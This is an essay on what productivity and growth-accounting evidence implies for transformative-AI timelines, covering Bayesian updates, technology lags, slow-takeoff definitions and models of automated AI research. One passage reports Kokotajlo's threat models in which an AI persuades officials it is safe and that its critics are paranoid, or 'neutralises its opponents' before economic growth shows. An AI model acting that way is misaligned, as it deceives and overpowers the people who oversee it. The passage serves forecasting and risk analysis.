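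Nominal AI GDP as a share of the economy is probably the most useful addition to productivity data. Measuring it requires no assumption about quality, and AI can't produce explosive growth through cheaper services alone while its share stays below 1 per cent. The share grew 2.3-fold in 2025. At that rate, it would reach 4 per cent in 2027, 10 per cent in 2028 and 24 per cent in 2029. A large share could still reflect a bubble in data centres, so analysts would want to separate what users pay for AI services from what companies spend on training. No statistical agency publishes either number, and Korinek and McKelvey's estimates end in 2025.

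## What the accounting evidence does to arguments about AI timelines

Four common arguments about when transformative AI will arrive draw on growth figures or the history of earlier technologies. The first is that it is far off because AI has added little to growth so far, and the second is that it is far off because new technologies spread slowly. The third is that a visible boom will come before the most powerful AI. The fourth is that AI could speed up its own development so much that past figures are no guide.

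### Do small gains mean a long wait?

1. AI has added little to measured growth.
2. If transformative AI were near, AI would already be adding a lot.
3. Therefore, transformative AI is far off.

Kokotajlo sometimes heard people argue that transformative AI had to be at least five years away, because otherwise AI would already be raising world output.

The first premise is sound. The Economist put AI's recent contribution to American productivity growth at 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points a year. But the second premise holds only for some paths to transformative AI. The table shows how much AI would be adding to annual growth in 2026, calculated backward from the year in which it adds 20 percentage points, the low end of Cotra's threshold.

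| Year in which AI adds 20 points | Points added in 2026 if the contribution doubles every year | Points added in 2026 if it doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 2029 | 2.5 | 0.31 |
| 2030 | 1.25 | 0.08 |
| 2032 | 0.31 | 0.005 |

If AI's contribution to growth doubled every year, economists would see a contribution of about 0.3 percentage points six years before explosive growth, or three years before if it doubled every six months.

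Bayes' rule determines how much a small contribution should change someone's mind. Their new odds on a hypothesis are their earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

In this illustration, "near" means that AI adds 20 percentage points to growth in 2029, and "distant" means that it keeps adding about 0.3 points for many years. The evidence is that American labour productivity grew by 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, 0.7 points above its earlier ten-year average. Under the earlier assumptions about noise in the quarterly figures, that difference has a standard error of about 0.84 points.

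If the contribution doubles every year on the way to 2029, AI should have added 2.5 points in 2026, so the reading is 1.8 points too low. If transformative AI is distant, the reading is 0.4 points too high. With normally distributed errors, the likelihood ratio is

exp(−½ × (1.8/0.84)²) / exp(−½ × (0.4/0.84)²) = 0.10/0.89 = 0.11

The reading is therefore about nine times as probable if transformative AI is distant as if it is near. But if the contribution doubles every six months, the near scenario also implies 0.3 points for 2026. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the reading shouldn't change anyone's estimate of when transformative AI will arrive.

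Two forecasts given to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) can serve as starting probabilities. Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, put the chance of AI that surpasses every human expert before 2029 at about 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo put it above 50 per cent.

| Probability of "near" before the evidence | After, if it doubles every year | After, if both paths are equally likely | After, if it doubles every six months |
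|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 12% | 20% |
| 50% | 10% | 36% | 50% |

These results show that the same figure can nearly rule out a scenario in which transformative AI arrives soon, or have no effect on its probability, depending on whether the scenario predicts visible gains beforehand. They don't correct either man's view, since both were forecasting AI's abilities, not growth, and could already take the productivity data into account.

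In the middle column, the path that doubles every six months accounts for nine-tenths of the remaining probability of "near". So a small contribution makes near transformative AI less likely, but also reduces the chance of seeing it in growth figures well in advance.

Another year of data would help somewhat to distinguish the scenarios. On the faster path, AI's contribution reaches 1.25 points in 2027, so a measured contribution of 0.3 points would roughly halve the odds of that path relative to the "distant" scenario. It would not be evidence against a scenario in which AI's contribution jumps without build-up.

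### Do the lags of earlier technologies apply?

1. Earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to raise growth noticeably.
2. AI will take about as long.
3. Therefore, transformative AI is decades away.

The lags between new technologies and their economic effects seem to be shrinking, which would suggest a shorter one for AI. The lag for steam was about 80 years. Individual electric motors became common in factories about 40 years after the first power stations, and American productivity growth picked up 36 years after the invention of the microchip.

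But there are only three cases, and the lags depend on when one starts and stops counting. Aghion and Bunel use a lag of about 30 years for electricity, according to Cunningham. Goldman Sachs's economists think productivity booms usually start about 20 years after a breakthrough, when half of businesses have adopted it. For computers, one could stop counting in 1974–90, when IT was already adding more to growth than steam ever had. That period began only 15 years after the microchip was invented.

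The next table extends these lags to AI. The first two rows assume that each lag is a fixed percentage shorter than the one before, and the last row assumes no trend. AI's starting date is also debatable. It could be 2012, when neural networks made a breakthrough in image recognition; 2017, when researchers published the transformer; or 2022, when ChatGPT appeared.

| Lags for steam, electricity and computers | Lag for AI | Counting from 2012 | Counting from 2017 | Counting from 2022 |
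|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 40 and 36 years, shrinking | 24 years | 2036 | 2041 | 2046 |
| 80, 30 and 15 years, shrinking | 6 years | 2018 | 2023 | 2028 |
| 80, 40 and 36 years, averaged | 52 years | 2064 | 2069 | 2074 |

The history is consistent with a noticeable productivity gain from AI at any date from 2018 to 2074, but it gives no date for transformative AI. Steam, electricity and computers never came close to adding 20 percentage points to growth. Taken at face value, this is evidence that AI won't be transformative at all, not that it will take decades to become so.

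The lags also had causes that may not apply to AI, such as the need for better boilers and redesigned factories. AI may be able to do some of the reorganising itself. But the software company whose engineers doubled their output soon ran short of people to review it, and most firms face more obstacles than a software company.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Arvind Narayanan (2026) argues that AI is a "normal technology", "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Even then, Narayanan thinks no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. This seems right for hospitals and law firms, which have to change how they operate to use a new model. The argument is weaker for AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research as soon as they have trained it.

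### Will growth speed up first?

1. Before anyone builds the most powerful AI, weaker AI will be good enough to raise growth a great deal.
2. Firms will adopt the weaker AI before the more powerful kind arrives.
3. Therefore, people will see growth accelerate first.

According to Kokotajlo's summary, Paul Christiano, former head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles within four years before its first one-year doubling begins.

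Output that doubles in four years grows by 19 per cent a year, almost enough to meet Cotra's threshold for transformative AI. Christiano's slow takeoff would therefore give people several years' warning of the one-year doubling, but not of transformative AI itself. They would need to notice a much smaller acceleration to foresee that.

Some people have gone further and expected the smaller acceleration to come years before the larger one. Kokotajlo was told that anyone who gave a 50 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2032 should give almost the same chance of 8 per cent world growth by 2025. World output grew by about 3 per cent in 2025, so anyone who accepted that reasoning should now have almost ruled out transformative AI by 2032. But if AI's contribution to growth doubles every year and reaches 20 percentage points in 2032, it would have been only 0.16 points in 2025.

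Kokotajlo's main objection is that GDP is the wrong thing to watch. People who worry about AI risk care about the "point of no return", when humanity loses most of its ability to prevent a disaster. Advances in AI would cause both that loss and faster growth, but different abilities might cause each, after different delays. Kokotajlo gives several reasons why the point of no return might come first:

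- **Cost.** To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces. A single system that costs a million dollars a day could still be the power behind a political faction.
- **Time.** Companies need years to design products, build factories and make robots. An AI system might need much less time to persuade officials that it is safe and that its critics are paranoid.
- **Secrecy.** Rival governments might keep their best AI off the market.

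Kokotajlo uses European conquest as a historical example. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth did not accelerate much until about 1850. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on such analogies.

Growth can also be a poor guide to how much warning people get. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, weaker AI is very profitable and everyone is alarmed, but robots and other products take years to spread. World growth then jumps from 3 to 300 per cent a year, with no period of growth around 30 per cent in between. In another, a government builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The AI soon neutralises its opponents but is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so output still doubles in four years before it doubles in one. This counts as a slow takeoff by the GDP definition, although the decisive events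 came early.

There are at least three answers to Kokotajlo. One is that these scenarios show only that growth could speed up after the point of no return, as Kokotajlo agrees. It could also do so years earlier. A large acceleration would therefore still be good evidence of powerful AI, even though ordinary growth would be poor evidence of safety.

Another is that the economic premise may survive with a better measure than GDP, such as AI companies' revenue. These companies need customers or investors to pay for their computing, so their revenue could rise long before GDP does. Kokotajlo himself now uses revenue data. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) used it as one way to predict when a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, although the team preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up those engineers.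 Revenue has its own problems. By November 2026, Patel was asking Christiano why revenue growth was slowing when AI progress seemed to have doubled its pace (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026).

The third is that slow takeoff is still a useful idea when it isn't defined by GDP growth. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”*, a short forum post, suggests that governments might keep very capable AI out of industries such as housing and medicine. People would then have years of experience with strong AI without much economic growth. One suggestion in the discussion is to ask which statistics would have shown that computers were replacing typists.

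Charles Jones, an economist who expects slow growth, gives Kokotajlo some support in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He compares the economy to a chain. Strengthening a chain requires fixing nearly all its weak links, but breaking one link can ruin it. So AI that is superhuman only at software might add little to growth and still let someone hack the financial system.

Christiano has also become less confident that superintelligence is far off. In the November interview, he put the chance of it arriving within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. World output can't double in that time at anything like current growth rates. Output could still take four years to double after superintelligence arrives, so Christiano's old definition might be met without giving any warning.

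### Could automated research cause a break?

1. AI may soon do most of the research that improves AI.
2. Better AI would then speed up research, which would produce still better AI.
3. Accounts of AI's past contribution to growth can't include this feedback, because people were still doing most of the research.
4. Therefore, growth could accelerate far beyond anything in those accounts.

The feedback doesn't guarantee acceleration, because new ideas get harder to find. A simplified model with one technology shows what it requires. Let A be the quality of AI software, R the amount of research effort and *c* a constant:

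ΔA/A = c × R × A^(−β)

The number β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.8, researchers need 1.74 times as much effort to keep up the same rate of progress each time A doubles.

Suppose AI does a fraction *f* of research tasks and the numbers of human researchers and computers stay fixed. If research effort rises in proportion to A^f, the rate of progress is proportional to A^(f − β), so progress speeds up only if *f* is larger than β.

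With β at 0.8 and half the tasks automated, the exponent is −0.3, so the rate of progress halves each time the software gets ten times better. With all the tasks automated, the exponent is +0.2, and the rate doubles each time the software gets 32 times better. A forecaster with perfect data from the period when half the tasks were automated would have projected a slowdown.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) study a network of research fields instead of a single field, and add two kinds of feedback. Progress in one field can help others, as when better software helps engineers design chips, and higher output can pay for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of feedback together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

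In the simplified model, the extra feedback from a richer economy paying for more computing could make progress accelerate when it would otherwise slow. With β at 1.2, the exponent is −0.2 even with full automation. If the extra computing adds 0.3, the exponent becomes +0.1.

Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. When AI did all software research and only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, their model reached a singularity within six years. The result is striking because so little of the work outside software research was automated, but it comes from a simulation and depends on how hard ideas are to find.

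Other researchers are less sure that software would be enough. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but might not produce one alone. Forethought's *Once AI Research Is Automated Will AI Progress Accelerate* gives about a 50 per cent chance that software improvements alone could sustain accelerating progress. The figure is about 65 per cent for better chip technology and 80 per cent for producing more chips. These estimates are judgements and apply only once AI has taken over the research.

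Jones objects that research, like the rest of the economy, consists of tasks that depend on one another. Computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still decide which matrix to invert. In the simplified model, more software makes up for scarce researchers quite easily. If that isn't true in practice, the remaining human tasks hold research back until AI can do nearly all of them.

The formula used earlier for tasks also applies to output. If software is 2 per cent of the economy and becomes infinitely productive, output rises by 4 per cent with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and by only 2 per cent if people can't substitute software for anything else.

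In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) used growth accounting to estimate how automation has worked so far. They found that within tasks, capital's productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labour's. Firms therefore gain mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. According to Markus' Academy, a Princeton webinar series, this accounts for about half of past growth. But TFP growth can slow even while automation advances, because people still have to do the tasks that improve slowly.

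Their model produces explosive growth after a delay of about 75 years. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites the model's forecasts that output will be 4 per cent higher by 2040 and that people might detect an explosion some time after 2100. Coey thinks bottlenecks explain most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers.

The model's results vary greatly with the speed of automation. In the fastest scenario Jones and Tonetti consider, growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), calls even this too slow and predicts at least 30 per cent, arguing that AI will automate work sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume.

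Past growth accounts can show how much automation mattered when firms automated tasks at the old pace, but not how quickly AI will take over the remaining tasks. Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks exist, but find that they don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. The two camps therefore disagree more about how long bottlenecks will last than about how they work.

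### What current forecasts rest on

The shortest recent forecasts depend heavily on evidence from inside one company. A small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, growth in computing did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

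The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group to which Kokotajlo belongs, shortened its timelines five days after the report came out. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which is close to 2^0.8. Raising METR's figure of 1.4 to the same power gives only 1.3.

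All of the update's authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

Several simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The full model gave February 2027 when restricted to simulations that matched a speed-up of 1.7. But three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of that model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4 per cent. This is a reason both to take the new evidence seriously and to doubt the model.

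Other short forecasts rely partly on the same evidence as this one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses the same METR report and finds that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites the report alongside AI's rapid progress in mathematics and expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. If METR has overestimated the speed-up, all three forecasts lose support. Many of the low economic forecasts similarly depend on one study of computer vision.

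A research speed-up of this kind would barely show in the national accounts. Statisticians generally value a company's own research at what it costs, so if Anthropic makes twice as much progress with the same budget, recorded investment doesn't change. The effect would appear only when customers paid for the better models or produced more with them.

Erdil gives less weight to this feedback. In the debate with Kokotajlo, he put the chance of a software-only singularity over the next three years at 10 to 20 per cent. He gave a low figure because he thinks the evidence is too weak to show that better software can keep accelerating progress when computing and data are fixed. His median date for full automation is 2040.

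Erdil also forecasts slower growth than a model he helped build. Cunningham reports that GATE, a model of AI and the economy from the research group Epoch AI, predicts world growth of 30 per cent a year by 2035 with its default settings. In GATE, growth may pass 20 per cent when AI has automated only 30 per cent of tasks. Erdil said he did not expect such growth in the United States over the next ten years.

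Of the 14 economic forecasts in Cunningham's list, only GATE and Korinek and Suh's simulation predict more than 3 extra percentage points of growth a year. Most of the others, including Acemoglu's, treat AI as a one-time gain. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, for example, projects that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 per cent by 2035, nearly 3 per cent by 2055 and 3.7 per cent by 2075. The largest yearly contribution, 0.2 points, comes in 2032. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements assume that AI adds 1.5 points to productivity growth for ten years. This makes GDP almost 30 per cent higher, with the fastest growth during that decade.

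These models can't produce a lasting acceleration because their designers did not include one. Their results therefore estimate what AI would add if it did not transform the economy, and provide little evidence about whether it will.

| Forecaster | Forecast | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can replace the best AI researchers in 2027 | Mainly the research speed-up at Anthropic |
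| Erdil | Full automation, with a median date of 2040 | Doubt that software improvements can sustain a feedback loop |
| Jones and Tonetti | Output 4 per cent higher by 2040 | Growth accounts of past automation |
| Most economists in Cunningham's list | 0.07 to 2.8 extra points of growth a year, usually for about a decade | Exposed tasks, cost savings and earlier technologies |

The forecasts conflict less over the next few years than their dates suggest, because they concern different events. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) notes that Jones expects AI's abilities to keep growing very rapidly but predicts only a modest effect on growth in the medium term. AI could replace the best AI researchers in 2027 and GDP could still grow at an ordinary rate in 2028. By the late 2030s, it would be easy to tell 30 per cent growth from an economy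 only 4 per cent larger than it would have been without AI.
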